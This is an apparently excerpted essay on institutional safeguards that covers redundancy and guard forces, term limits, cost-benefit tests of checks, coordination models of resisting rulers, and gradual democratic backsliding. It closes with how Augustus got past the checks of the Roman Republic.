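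Later attempts to replicate the result largely failed. One team retested the two lower minimums in three rounds with 364 participants and found mostly small hidden costs. But its participants answered a questionnaire about imaginary workplaces much as the original participants had, so people may expect to resent control more than they do when money is at stake. Other experimenters found that agents minded the minimum less if it was not aimed at them in particular, or if it protected the principal's own money.

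The safest conclusion is that control sometimes reduces goodwill, mainly when it looks like a personal judgment. This favours structural safeguards, which can apply to everyone who holds a post. A new rule that follows a supervisor's quarrel with one clerk is likely to cause more resentment than a rule that covered every clerk from the start. In the experiment, the worst an agent could do was give nothing, so it had no equivalent of a catastrophe.

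### How extra guards can reduce security

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives three reasons, and Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long extracts from them.

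An extra component can fail in a way that disables all the others. In Sagan's example, 40 per cent of an aircraft's engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines. Suppose each engine has a 10 per cent chance of failing, a rate set far too high to keep the numbers readable, and the plane can fly on any one engine. The chance of a crash is then 10 per cent with one engine, 8.2 per cent with two, 11.5 per cent with three and 15.1 per cent with four. Boeing used an analysis of this kind in choosing two engines for its 777.

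An armed guard can fail in the same way. In 1984 Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi received death threats after she sent the army against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, and officials put more guards at her residence. On 31 October two Sikh guards killed her, one a long-standing favourite and the other newly added. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her house. She objected to singling out Sikhs, which a limit on the number of armed guards of any religion near her would have avoided. The guide also cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

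Whether an extra person adds danger depends on what that person can do alone. A second keyholder can't open a vault alone, but an extra armed guard beside a prime minister can kill her on his own. Sagan's first argument is therefore a strong objection to adding guards but a weak one to the two-person rule.

**Shirking.** People take less care when they believe others will catch a mistake. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. The argument applies to two-person rules, since each member of a pair may rely on the other.

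Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75 per cent effective when working alone. Each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* presents similar figures as research findings about witnesses who report crimes. But Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that no public data show how strong the effect is among guards. He changed the assumption to see what would happen. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job, if each succeeds or fails independently:

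| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

On Sagan's assumption, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the force useless. On the mildest assumption, extra guards never do harm. The second guard helps in every column, which gives some support to the two-person rule. Bunn thought the first column implausible, since many sites employ large guard forces, and he proposed measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. He also noted that a site needs enough guards before it can apply a two-person rule to them.

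People who feel safer may take more risks. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets worried that cold weather would stiffen a rubber seal. Four senior managers there first supported a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold disabled both seals. Sagan's explanation, that the backup encouraged risk-taking, is compatible with other accounts that stress pressure to launch or NASA's habit of accepting small deviations. A government that keeps its nuclear force on higher alert because the weapons now have coded locks likewise loses some of the safety the locks added.

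Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, contends that Sagan's article overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer model of Sagan's three mechanisms. In the model, extra guards reduced security when a site's ability to supervise them did not grow with their number. Shirking made this worse, but risk-taking alone did not cause extra guards to reduce security. The model shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it contains no data from real guard forces.

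Norman identifies another problem, which affects the most conscientious staff. If a locked door keeps them from finishing their work, they prop it open with a waste basket, and if they must change long passwords often, they write them down. A burdensome safeguard can thus lead honest people to defeat it, as with the missile crews who left a blast door open.

Holding a key can also be dangerous. In 2004 the vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland could be opened only by two managers together. A gang kidnapped the families of two managers, made the men help, and took £26 million. The police later charged one of the men as a willing participant, and a court acquitted him. A two-person rule forces criminals to coerce two people instead of one, which is harder but puts a second family at risk.

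### Experience lost to term limits

Term limits remove officeholders just as they have learned the job. American state legislatures provide the best evidence, because only some have them. In 1990, California voters approved Proposition 140, which limited legislators to six years in the Assembly and eight in the Senate.

*How Have Term Limits Affected the California Legislature?*, from the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), summarizes a study PPIC published in 2004. In it, the political scientists Bruce Cain and Thad Kousser used bill histories, votes and budget figures to compare the legislature before and after the limits. They found that committees came to screen out fewer bills and that other legislators became more likely to rewrite committees' work later. The legislature also became less likely to change the governor's budget, and PPIC reports that legislative oversight of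 the executive declined significantly. New members learned faster than their predecessors had, but frequent changes of leadership hurt the legislature. Willie Brown gave up the Assembly speakership in 1995 after more than 14 years, and by early 2004 the Assembly was on its eighth speaker since then. Party infighting explains some of the early changes of speaker.

Cain and Kousser also found little or no effect on the breadth or complexity of bills. Term limits may not be the only cause of the problems they did find, since Proposition 140 also cut the legislature's budget by more than a third, and many expert staff left.

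A three-year study of several states found that term limits had weakened legislatures against governors, most visibly in budgets, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report Chronicles Downside of Term Limits* (2006). Some legislatures were adapting by training new members for longer and choosing leaders up to a year in advance. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* adds that many members hope for a senior state job after they leave, which gives them a reason not to offend the executive they are supposed to check. Members in their last permitted term also tend to sponsor fewer bills and miss more votes, perhaps because they no longer need to please voters.

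The term limits remained popular with voters, and the Center for Governmental Studies' *Citizen Legislators or Political Musical Chairs?* credits them with speeding up the growth of minority representation in California. But the limits, which were meant to keep legislators from becoming entrenched, also weakened the legislature's check on the governor.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A safeguard is worth having if the harm it can be expected to prevent each year exceeds its yearly burden, including expense, delay, lost goodwill and any new risks. The expected harm prevented is *p* × *s* × *H*, where *p* is the chance of an abuse in a given year, *s* is the share of such abuses the safeguard would stop, and *H* is the harm an abuse would do. Usually nobody knows *p*, so it helps to work out how large it would have to be to justify the safeguard.

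The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is an example, with invented but plausible figures. Without the rule, 10,000 people would sometimes be alone with a weapon. Applying it takes 2,000 extra staff at $150,000 each, or $300 million a year. One unauthorized explosion would kill 100,000 people, a harm of $1 trillion at $10 million a life, which is roughly the value American regulators use. If the rule stopped every attempt, it would be worth its cost as long as the yearly chance of an explosion without it was above 3 in 10,000. That averages 3 in 100 million per person, and no screening programme could show that its staff were that reliable.

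Lost goodwill hardly changes the answer. If resentment reduced everyone's work by a tenth, the rule would cost another $150 million a year, and the break-even chance would rise to 4.5 in 100 million. If the rule also stopped only half of all attempts, that chance would double to 9 in 100 million.

A university department might require a second signature on every expense claim under $50. If its 200 staff submit 4,000 such claims a year, and each signature takes five minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, the rule costs $20,000 a year. Even if every claim were for the full $50, the total would be $200,000, so the rule would pay for itself only if more than 10 per cent of that money were claimed falsely. If 2 per cent were, the department would spend $20,000 to save at most $4,000. If the rule also annoyed each member of staff into doing one hour less unpaid work a year, that would cost another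 $12,000.

Checking one claim in 20 at random would cost $1,000. Someone who made a false claim every month would have a 46 per cent chance of being checked within a year. Honest staff would hardly notice, and the department could scrutinise anyone it caught more closely, as Pettit recommends.

The same comparison suggests that term limits suit presidents better than ordinary legislators. A president who stays too long can take over the courts and the army. A single member of California's 80-seat Assembly can do little alone, but losing experienced members affects every budget. A legislature can instead limit how long members hold its most powerful posts. Since 1995, Republicans in the US House of Representatives have generally allowed a member to chair the same committee for no more than six years. Chairs who step down can stay in Congress and keep using what they have learned.

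## Who enforces the rules, and why small steps escape them

House Republicans can make a committee chair step down after six years because they vote on who holds the post. It is less obvious why a president who commands an army would step down. A court can rule that his term is over, but it has no soldiers, and the officers who could remove him are used to taking his orders.

The usual answer is that courts and rival branches hold a ruler to the constitution. Levinson (2011), a law professor, objects, much as Gordon Tullock did, that the ruler might override them too. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) found in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that most scholars assume either a government strong enough to punish lawbreakers or people who like to follow rules. Neither assumption explains what would stop a ruler who breaks the law.

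### A ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treated the defence of rights as a problem of coordination. A ruler obeys a limit if he expects people to resist together when he breaks it, and people resist if they expect others to join them.

Suppose a ruler can seize the land of one of two groups, and fails only if both resist. He goes after group A. If he succeeds, A loses 100 and B loses 40, because he may turn on B next, when A can no longer help. A group loses 15 by resisting, whether or not the resistance succeeds. These figures are illustrative.

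| | B resists | B stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A −15, B −15 | A −115, B −40 |
| **A stays home** | A −100, B −55 | A −100, B −40 |

The game has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither group gains by changing only its own choice. If both resist, a group that stayed home instead would lose 100 or 40 rather than 15. If both stay home, a group that resisted alone would lose an extra 15. Both groups prefer joint resistance, but both can end up staying home because neither gains by resisting alone. A ruler who expects joint resistance leaves everyone's land alone, so nobody may ever see the threat that restrains him.

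He can also break up the alliance. If he gives B a share of the land worth 30, B's loss falls to 10, which is less than the cost of resisting, so A loses B's support. This fits the argument of *The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on the rule of law, that legal limits last longer where the law treats people more equally. People whom the law doesn't protect have little reason to defend it.

A group gains by resisting when the chance that the other group will resist, multiplied by the harm, is more than 15. For Group A, that chance must be above 15 per cent, and for Group B, above about 38 per cent.

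A clear rule raises that confidence. If everyone knows that the ruler may not take land without a court order and he takes it without one, A and B both see the breach, and each knows that the other sees it. If the rule requires only that he act reasonably, B may think the seizure reasonable. A may then stay home for fear that B thinks so, even if B is ready to help.

Weingast applied his theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II, supported by the Tories, drove their rivals, the Whigs, out of much of local government. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well, and leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The next year Parliament listed things a monarch must not do, such as suspending laws or keeping an army in peacetime without its consent, which gave Whigs and Tories the same limits to defend.

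Rulers also depend on the people who carry out their orders. Suppose a ruler tells 1,000 police officers to arrest the opposition, and can punish at most 50 of them for refusing. If 50 refuse, he can punish them all, but if 500 refuse, each runs a risk of only one in ten. Dragu and Polborn argue that human rights laws can help administrators coordinate their refusals, provided that the laws are common knowledge. If they are right, publicizing a law helps to enforce it.

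Whether rulers follow the rules also depends on what they stand to lose. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, note that the American constitution has lasted more than two centuries, while most national constitutions last less than two decades. They think a lasting constitution must make violations easy to recognize and lower the stakes of politics. A president who can lose an election and keep his freedom has less reason to fight the result.

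### Ten steps of ten

Gradual subversion means removing a check by many steps, each too small or too lawful in form to provoke resistance. Suppose a ruler wants to take 100 from each group. If he takes it all at once, people who are 15 per cent sure of one another's support will resist. If he takes 10 at a time, nobody will resist any single step for its own sake, however sure they are of support, because resisting would lose them 15 to save 10. After ten steps he has taken 100.

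| Size of each step | Steps needed to take 100 | How sure each group must be of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 15% |
| 50 | 2 | 30% |
| 20 | 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | Resisting a single step never pays |

Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, quotes the political scientist James Fearon on the small steps a ruler may take. The ruler may accuse an opponent of a crime, buy or quietly threaten newspapers, pack the electoral commission with supporters, and add votes in a few places. Fearon argues that no single step is a clear signal to rebel.

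### Why people who see it coming may not resist

People who foresee all ten steps can resist the first one, losing 15 to save 100. This works only if resisting once ends the whole attempt. If the ruler withdraws the step and tries again each year, they lose 150 by resisting all ten times, more than the 100 he is trying to take.

People also have to guess what he intends, because most small changes to the rules are not the start of a seizure of power. Let *c* be the chance that he means to take everything, and suppose that otherwise he will stop after this step. The average loss from letting the step pass is 10 + 90*c*. Even if a single act of resistance would stop him for good, resisting is worthwhile only when *p* is more than 15/(10 + 90*c*).

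| Chance that he means to take everything | How sure each group must be of the other |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 5% | Resisting never pays |

Waiting gives people better evidence of his intentions but leaves them less to save. After six steps only 40 remains, so even people certain of his plan must be 38 per cent sure that others will join them before resisting is worthwhile. By then he may also control the police and the courts, which would raise the loss from resisting above 15.

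Ingham adds that a leader can wear down people's trust in one another without breaking any rule. In 2016 Republican senators refused to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. Ingham thinks they may have broken no rule still in force, because Democrats had earlier blocked many nominees to lower courts. But some people saw an abuse and others a legitimate tactic, and each group could conclude that the other cared more about party than about fair rules. Each such episode lowers *p* for the next one, so an aspiring autocrat has reason to look for lawful acts that seem dubious.

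Ingham's argument is theoretical, and the paper uses American cases to illustrate it, not to test it. On the basis of this argument, Ingham advises officials to avoid acts whose legitimacy people will dispute, but admits that this restraint can sometimes weaken democracy in other ways.

A public that resists too readily is also dangerous. Many of the people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 wrongly believed that the election had been stolen, so they would have seen themselves as defending the rules.

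### Two models without confusion

Two recent models suggest that a leader can seize power gradually even when the people who could stop the leader understand what is happening. In a survey of such models, Grillo and colleagues distinguish leaders who extend their powers from leaders who manipulate elections. They also distinguish constraints imposed by voters from constraints imposed by other elites, such as judges.

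*Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2023) models an executive who faces a court. In each period she claims more authority, and the court either approves the claim or rules against her, which permanently ends her efforts to gain power. The court wants to limit her, but it also wants her to be able to deal with crises. In the model, the court is always willing to approve more authority, even when electoral competition is strong.

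Suppose a claim would do 2 units of harm to liberty, while permanently freezing the executive's powers would do 5 units of harm through badly handled crises, so the court approves the claim. The court would refuse a claim that did 8 units of harm, so the executive makes one that does 2 this year and another that does 2 next year. Approving looks safe each time, because the court can still refuse the following year.

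An earlier version of the paper concluded that separated powers "cannot permanently constrain individual ambitions", which is too strong a claim about real governments. Colombia's court refused Álvaro Uribe a third consecutive term, and legislatures sometimes take power back, as the US Congress did with its 1974 law on withheld spending after President Richard Nixon had refused to spend money it had approved. The model is also too optimistic in one respect, because its executive obeys a refusal and never tries again. President Trump turned to another tariff law as soon as the Supreme Court ruled against him.

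*Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, by Luo and Przeworski, presents a model in which voters constrain the government. It defines backsliding as a process in which the government takes every opportunity to reduce citizens' ability to remove it by democratic means. In the model, democracy is safe when the competing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to voters.

Very popular and very unpopular incumbents are both dangerous. If voters expect to be 30 better off under the incumbent than under a rival, and value the power they would lose to remove him later under a new electoral law at only 10, they may knowingly accept the law. Forteza and colleagues' experiment supports this, since some participants paid to remove a check that was protecting them. An unpopular incumbent expects to lose a fair election, so he has little to lose by tampering with one.

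Luo and Przeworski's definition describes a government that takes every chance to entrench itself. Real governments take only some of those chances, and voters have to judge them before any pattern is complete.

### What has happened since 2000

Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, studied sixteen cases in Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States. They attribute backsliding to polarization, rulers' control of the legislature, and the incremental nature of abuses, which "divide and disorient oppositions". They chose countries where backsliding had occurred, so their cases show how it works but not how often small abuses lead to it.

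Hungary between 2010 and 2014 is an example. The Fidesz party won about 53 per cent of the vote in 2010 and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution. It repealed a clause that required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to write a new constitution, and then wrote one without the opposition. It took control of choosing constitutional judges, lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, and redrew the electoral districts. In 2014 it won two-thirds of the seats again, with about 45 per cent of the vote. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele called the result a "Frankenstate" because the government assembled it from rules that worked acceptably in other democracies.

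Researchers disagree about how common this has become. The best-known measures come from V-Dem, a project based in Sweden that asks thousands of experts to score countries, and they show a worldwide decline in democracy. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at indicators that need less judgment, such as how well governing parties do in elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. To explain the difference, they considered whether experts had become too gloomy or leaders were using subtler methods that such indicators miss.

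The second explanation is what we would expect from the ten-step example, but it is also convenient, because it treats missing evidence as evidence of subtlety. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* tested the charge that experts are too gloomy indirectly, using surveys of political scientists about American democracy. Those who had worked as V-Dem coders, or who often criticized the state of American democracy on Twitter, were no more pessimistic than other respondents. This counts against the idea that V-Dem recruits unusually gloomy people, but it can't rule out pessimism shared by all experts.

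V-Dem's defenders add that supposedly objective counts involve many hidden judgments, such as which elections to include. According to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025), subjective measures are more open to bias, while objective ones can miss parts of the process that are hard to measure. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng replied to their critics that they had wanted to start a debate, not settle the global trend. That trend is therefore uncertain, but the evidence from individual countries such as Hungary, Venezuela and El Salvador doesn't depend on these indices.

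*Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds that democracies more often survived backsliding than broke down between 1920 and 2019, and attributes this to wealth and the momentum of competition between parties. This is only partly reassuring, because a democracy can survive with weaker courts. The finding also affects how readily people should resist, because if most governments that take a first step never take the last one, an observer who knows nothing else should put *c* below a half.

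### Designs against small steps

A bright line is a limit that anyone can see a ruler cross, usually because it is a date or a number. Examples are a fixed election day and a president's last day in office. If the government cancels the vote, the whole country notices at once. By contrast, Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution allowed rule by decree in vaguely defined emergencies.

Bright lines help people coordinate, and they also make a small breach stronger evidence of what the ruler intends. In the example, nobody resists a step that does 10 units of harm if people see only a 5 per cent chance that the ruler wants everything. If the same step crosses a well-known line, and people then put the chance at 50 per cent, resisting is worthwhile for anyone who is at least 27 per cent sure of support.

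The weakness of clear rules is that a careful ruler goes right up to the line or gets someone to move it. Some abuses also have no natural line. Ingham points out that the rule against prosecuting opponents for political reasons may be clear, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a prosecutor has broken it.

In a cumulative review, someone judges the total change instead of the latest step. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000 and add up the deposits they know one customer has made in a day, so splitting the money doesn't avoid a report. Splitting it to avoid a report is a crime.

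Courts rarely consider the combined effect of several laws, because they decide one case about one law. The European Commission came closer to doing so in December 2017, when it objected to more than 13 Polish laws, passed over two years, that together affected the whole justice system. The Commission recognized their combined effect but could not impose sanctions itself. Under the EU's treaties, every other member government had to agree that Poland had seriously breached the union's values, and Hungary promised to refuse. The other governments never voted on it, and the Commission closed the case in 2024, after Polish voters had changed their government.

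A reviewer also needs a fixed starting point. Someone who compares each year only with the year before will report ten changes of 10 but miss the total change of 100.

**Unamendable clauses.** Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, the federal system or the protection of human dignity. Such a clause leaves a ruler no lawful way to abolish what it protects. The ruler has to break the constitution openly or find judges who will remove the clause, as Honduras's supreme court did with an unamendable term limit.

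These clauses can protect bad rules too. The American constitution says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, therefore has as many senators as California, with about 39 million, and other states can't change this through the usual amendment process.

Term limits work by default expiry, meaning that authority ends unless others renew it. Nobody has to notice an abuse for the authority to end, but someone other than its holder must decide on renewal. American presidents can renew their own national emergencies every year, so the yearly deadline restrains them very little.

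Default expiry shifts the need to coordinate from a measure's opponents to its supporters. To end an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress needs two-thirds of each house. If emergencies lapsed unless both houses renewed them, a majority in either house could end one by voting against renewal. The House's vote against the emergency concerning Canada would then have been enough to end it.

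England adopted a version of this in 1689. Parliament made military discipline lawful for only a limited time, usually a year, and passed a new Mutiny Act almost every year for nearly two centuries. A king who stopped calling Parliament would soon have lost the legal power to punish deserters.

Renewal can become a habit. After bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in 1974, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in a few days. Parliament kept renewing or replacing the temporary powers until a permanent law took over in 2000. Expiry can also stop things people need. American agencies must stop much of their work when Congress fails to agree on yearly funding, and in 2025 a shutdown lasted 43 days.

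The timing of renewals also matters. If ten powers expire on ten different dates, legislators face ten small votes and may decide each time that a fight is not worth it. Giving all ten the same expiry date makes legislators vote on them as a whole.

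## How Augustus got past the checks of the Roman Republic

The Roman Republic relied on expiry dates more than most modern states do, with almost every office ending after a year. By tradition it began in 509 BC, when the Romans drove out their last king, and they designed many of its rules to prevent another king. The Republic lasted nearly five centuries. Augustus then ruled alone for more than forty years while leaving nearly all of its offices in place.

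The Romans never set out their constitution in a single document, so historians reconstruct it from statutes, custom and practice. Matsusaka (2026) surveys recent work on it and describes a system in which free men elected every magistrate and passed every law. Several checks limited the magistrates:

| Check | How it worked | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One-year offices | Consuls and most other magistrates left office after a year | To stop anyone from settling into power |
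| Paired consuls | Two consuls headed the government, and each could block the other | To divide a king's power |
| Tribunes' veto | The common people elected ten tribunes, any one of whom could stop an official's act inside the city | To protect citizens from magistrates |
| Minimum ages and intervals | A consul had to be about 42, have held lower offices, and wait ten years to serve again | To slow ambitious men down |
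| Appeal to the people | A citizen whom a magistrate condemned to death could appeal to an assembly | To prevent arbitrary executions |
| City boundary | A general lost his command when he crossed Rome's sacred boundary, and armed soldiers could enter only for a victory parade | To keep armies out of politics |
| Six-month dictatorship | In an emergency, a consul could name one man with no equal, who had to resign within six months | To allow one-man command without a permanent ruler |

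The tribunes had to be physically present to use their powers. They kept a post beside the Forum, according to ACOUP's *How to Roman Republic 101, Part IIIc* (2023), and could step in to stop an arrest. By the late Republic, magistrates were arresting opponents for show, knowing that a friendly tribune would free them.

These checks were much weaker outside the city. A tribune's protection ended about a mile beyond it. A governor in Spain or Syria had an army and no equal colleague, and the Senate, a council of former magistrates, could extend his command year after year. *Power and Process under the Republican Constitution* describes how Rome's growth threatened to overwhelm institutions built for a city-state. The Republic also had no police force. Nobles enforced the rules on one another because each wanted his own turn in office, but they had no way to stop a general who brought his army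 home.

### Exceptions that became precedents

Appian's *Civil Wars*, a Greek history from the second century AD, dates the start of political killing in Rome to 133 BC. That year the tribune Tiberius Gracchus got voters to dismiss a fellow tribune who had vetoed his land reform. A group of senators and their followers then killed Gracchus. Over the next ninety years, four generals weakened most of the remaining checks.

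Roman law then allowed a man only one consulship, but Gaius Marius won five in a row, from 104 to 100 BC, while Germanic tribes threatened Italy. He also enlisted men without property, who looked to their general for land when they retired.

Lucius Cornelius Sulla marched his army into Rome in 88 BC after his opponents gave his command to Marius. He took the city again in 82 and became dictator with no time limit. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, so the right of appeal no longer protected them. He also barred former tribunes from higher office to make the tribunate less attractive. Then he resigned, and he died in 78 BC.

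Pompey became consul in 70 BC, at 35, without having held any of the lower offices. Three years later the voters put him in command of the whole Mediterranean and its coasts to fight pirates. From 55 he governed Spain through deputies while he stayed near Rome, and in 52 he served for several months as sole consul.

Julius Caesar commanded in Gaul for almost ten years and led his army into Italy in 49 BC. After he defeated Pompey, the Senate made him dictator for a year, allowed him five consulships in a row and gave him the right to sit with the tribunes. Cassius Dio, a senator and historian of the early third century AD, says that Caesar could have taken all this by force and that the senators voted for it so that they would still seem free. Caesar became dictator for life early in 44 BC, and on 15 March a group of senators stabbed him to death.

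### A consul at nineteen

Caesar adopted his great-nephew Gaius Octavius, who was 18, in his will. Historians call him Octavian for the years before 27 BC, when he took the name Augustus. In the *Res Gestae*, an account of his deeds for display after his death, he says that he raised an army in his twentieth year, on his own initiative and at his own expense (translation in KPU's *Classical Roman Empire*). He held no office that entitled him to do so.

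The Senate accepted Octavian's private army because it needed troops against Mark Antony, who had been Caesar's fellow consul. It gave Octavian a command and a seat in the Senate, as the orator Cicero had proposed. Cicero reportedly joked that they should praise the young man, honour him and get rid of him.

In April 43 BC, the Senate's armies defeated Antony at Mutina, in northern Italy, but both consuls died from the fighting, leaving Octavian with most of the troops. Dio reports that while the outcome was still uncertain, the senators had forbidden anyone to hold office for more than a year, so that they could restrain the winner and blame the loser for the rule. After the battle, they had no army to enforce it.

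Octavian, who now used Caesar's name, sent centurions to Rome to demand the consulship for him. When senators objected to his age, the centurions listed earlier exceptions, including Pompey, as Appian says they had been instructed to do. Dio adds that one soldier touched his sword and said, "If you do not grant the consulship to Caesar, this shall grant it." The senators gave way, then regretted it, because they did not want soldiers to get used to governing by command. Octavian marched on the city, and the troops defending it joined him.

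In August the voters elected Octavian consul, though he was more than twenty years below the minimum age. The other consul could have blocked him, but that was his relative Quintus Pedius, whom Dio considers a subordinate. A tribune could also have objected, but Octavian's army was at hand. Octavian kept the form of an election and thanked the senators as if they had given him the office freely. Dio says they took pride in it as if they had.

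### Three men with a dictator's powers

Antony had abolished the dictatorship in 44 BC, after Caesar's murder. In November 43 he, Octavian and Marcus Lepidus, another of Caesar's generals, took much the same powers under a different name. The tribune Publius Titius proposed a law making them a board of three "for restoring the state", and an assembly passed it at once, without the usual interval for discussion. The law let the triumvirate, as the board is now known, choose magistrates in advance and kill citizens without trial. The three men had Cicero killed, and by Appian's count they condemned about 300 senators and 2,000 other wealthy men in all.

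The law followed the old forms in that a tribune had proposed it and it set a five-year limit. But when the five years ran out, the three renewed their own powers for five more, and Appian says they did not ask the people again. Each of them had only the other two to stop him. In 36 BC Octavian won over Lepidus's soldiers and forced him out of politics, leaving only Antony able to stop Octavian.

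In 32 BC both consuls sided with Antony. Octavian came to the Senate with armed supporters, and the consuls fled to Antony with several hundred senators. Octavian then had Rome declare war on Antony's ally and lover Cleopatra, the queen of Egypt, so that he could present a civil war as a foreign one. He also had the towns of Italy swear loyalty to him personally, which gave him a following that did not depend on any office. He defeated Antony and Cleopatra off Actium, in Greece, in 31 BC, and both killed themselves the next year.

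According to Dio's account, translated in the Classical Association's *Ancient History A Level Roman Period Study Timespan 1* (2026), magistrates normally walked ahead of the victorious general in a triumph, but Augustus had them walk behind him at his triumph in 29 BC.

### Handing back the Republic

In January 27 BC, Octavian told the Senate that he was giving up his powers. According to Dio, a few senators knew what he really wanted and applauded. Some believed him but disliked the idea, and those who saw through him did not dare to say so. The senators could see the applause but could not tell how many others would support an objection. They begged him to rule. He let them persuade him, and his first act was to get his bodyguard double pay.

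Octavian then agreed to govern only the provinces he called unsafe, and only for ten years. These were Spain, Gaul, Syria and their neighbours, most of which Pompey, Caesar and their ally Crassus had held in the 50s BC. The Senate kept the peaceful provinces. Dio says Octavian claimed to be taking on the hardships himself, but really wanted to leave the senators unarmed.

Dio exaggerates, because the Senate's governors still had some soldiers. Dio himself reports that a governor of Macedonia, one of the Senate's provinces, went to war a few years later. But most of the legions were in Octavian's provinces, where he appointed the commanders himself. He was using Pompey's Spanish arrangement on a much larger scale.

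The arrangement kept the form of a Senate vote, a fixed term and a consulship, but it bypassed the one-year limit on commands and the rule that a consul shared his power with an equal. A fellow consul or a tribune could have vetoed it, but the other consul that year was Marcus Agrippa, Octavian's closest friend and the commander who had won at Actium.

According to Dio, the Senate renewed Augustus's ten-year command for five years, then five more, then ten, ten and ten again, until he died in AD 14. Later emperors held a celebration every ten years as if renewing their rule. The title of Rich's 2012 study, *Making the Emergency Permanent*, describes the pattern well.

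The Senate also gave Octavian a new name. Dio says he wanted to be called Romulus, after Rome's founder and first king, until he saw that it made people suspect him of wanting to be king. He took "Augustus" instead, which means something like "revered".

In the *Res Gestae*, Augustus says he transferred the state to the Senate and people, and afterwards had no more power than his colleagues in each office. This was true of each office taken separately. His fellow consul had the same powers as consul, but did not also command most of the army or have a standing guard.

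### Powers without the offices

By 23 BC Augustus had been consul for nine years in a row. He was filling half the places in an office every noble wanted, and this was the least republican-looking part of his position. That summer, after nearly dying of an illness, he resigned outside the city so that nobody could stop him. He chose as his replacement a man who still openly honoured Caesar's assassin Brutus.

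In return the Senate gave him the powers of other offices without the offices themselves:

| Power | Rules for an ordinary holder | How Augustus held it |
|---|---|---|
| Tribune's veto and protection from harm | One year, with nine colleagues, open only to commoners | For life, without being a tribune |
| Governor's command | One province, lost on entering Rome | Many provinces, with authority over other governors, and kept inside the city |
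| Consul's dignity (from 19 BC) | One year, with one colleague | Twelve attendants and a seat between the two consuls |

Augustus could not become a tribune, because Caesar's adoption had made him a patrician, a member of the old nobility. He took the tribunes' power without the office, which avoided both this rule and the annual election. He later asked the Senate five times for a colleague in this power, so he shared it only when he wanted to. The ten elected tribunes could still veto in theory, but by 12 BC so few men wanted the post that Augustus had to legislate to find candidates. Dio says this was because the tribunes' power had been abolished.

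The Senate had to vote for Augustus's powers, and a serving tribune could have vetoed them. Objecting was harder because he seemed to be giving something up. Historians have long disagreed about exactly what he received in 19 BC, when Dio says he became consul for life. They also doubt that his command over the provinces was for life, since Dio himself records its renewals.

Ordinary Romans wanted Augustus to have more power. In 22 BC, during a plague and a famine, a crowd shut the senators in their meeting house and threatened to burn it down unless they made him dictator. He refused, and tore his clothes when he could not calm the crowd any other way. Dio says he refused because he already had more power than a dictator and did not want the resentment that came with the title. Augustus also declined to be censor for life, the post that controlled membership of the Senate, though he did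 much of the censors' work.

Not everyone accepted the new arrangement. When Augustus appeared uninvited at the trial of the governor of Macedonia, many jurors still voted to acquit. Some senators plotted to kill him, and when the plotters were tried in their absence, a few jurors voted to acquit even them. Augustus then changed the law so that juries trying absent defendants had to vote openly and could convict only if they were unanimous. A single juror could therefore prevent a conviction, but only by opposing Augustus in public.

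### The priesthood, the army's pay and the heirs

After losing his army, Lepidus had kept only the post of chief priest. People often urged Augustus to take it from him, but he waited until Lepidus died and had himself elected in 12 BC. The office was traditionally held for life, so by waiting he broke no rule. He gained authority over a state religion whose priests could delay public business by finding bad omens. The jurist Antistius Labeo once nominated Lepidus for the Senate. When Augustus threatened to punish him, Labeo asked what harm there was in it, since Augustus himself let Lepidus remain chief priest. Augustus dropped the matter, as the joke was no threat to his power.

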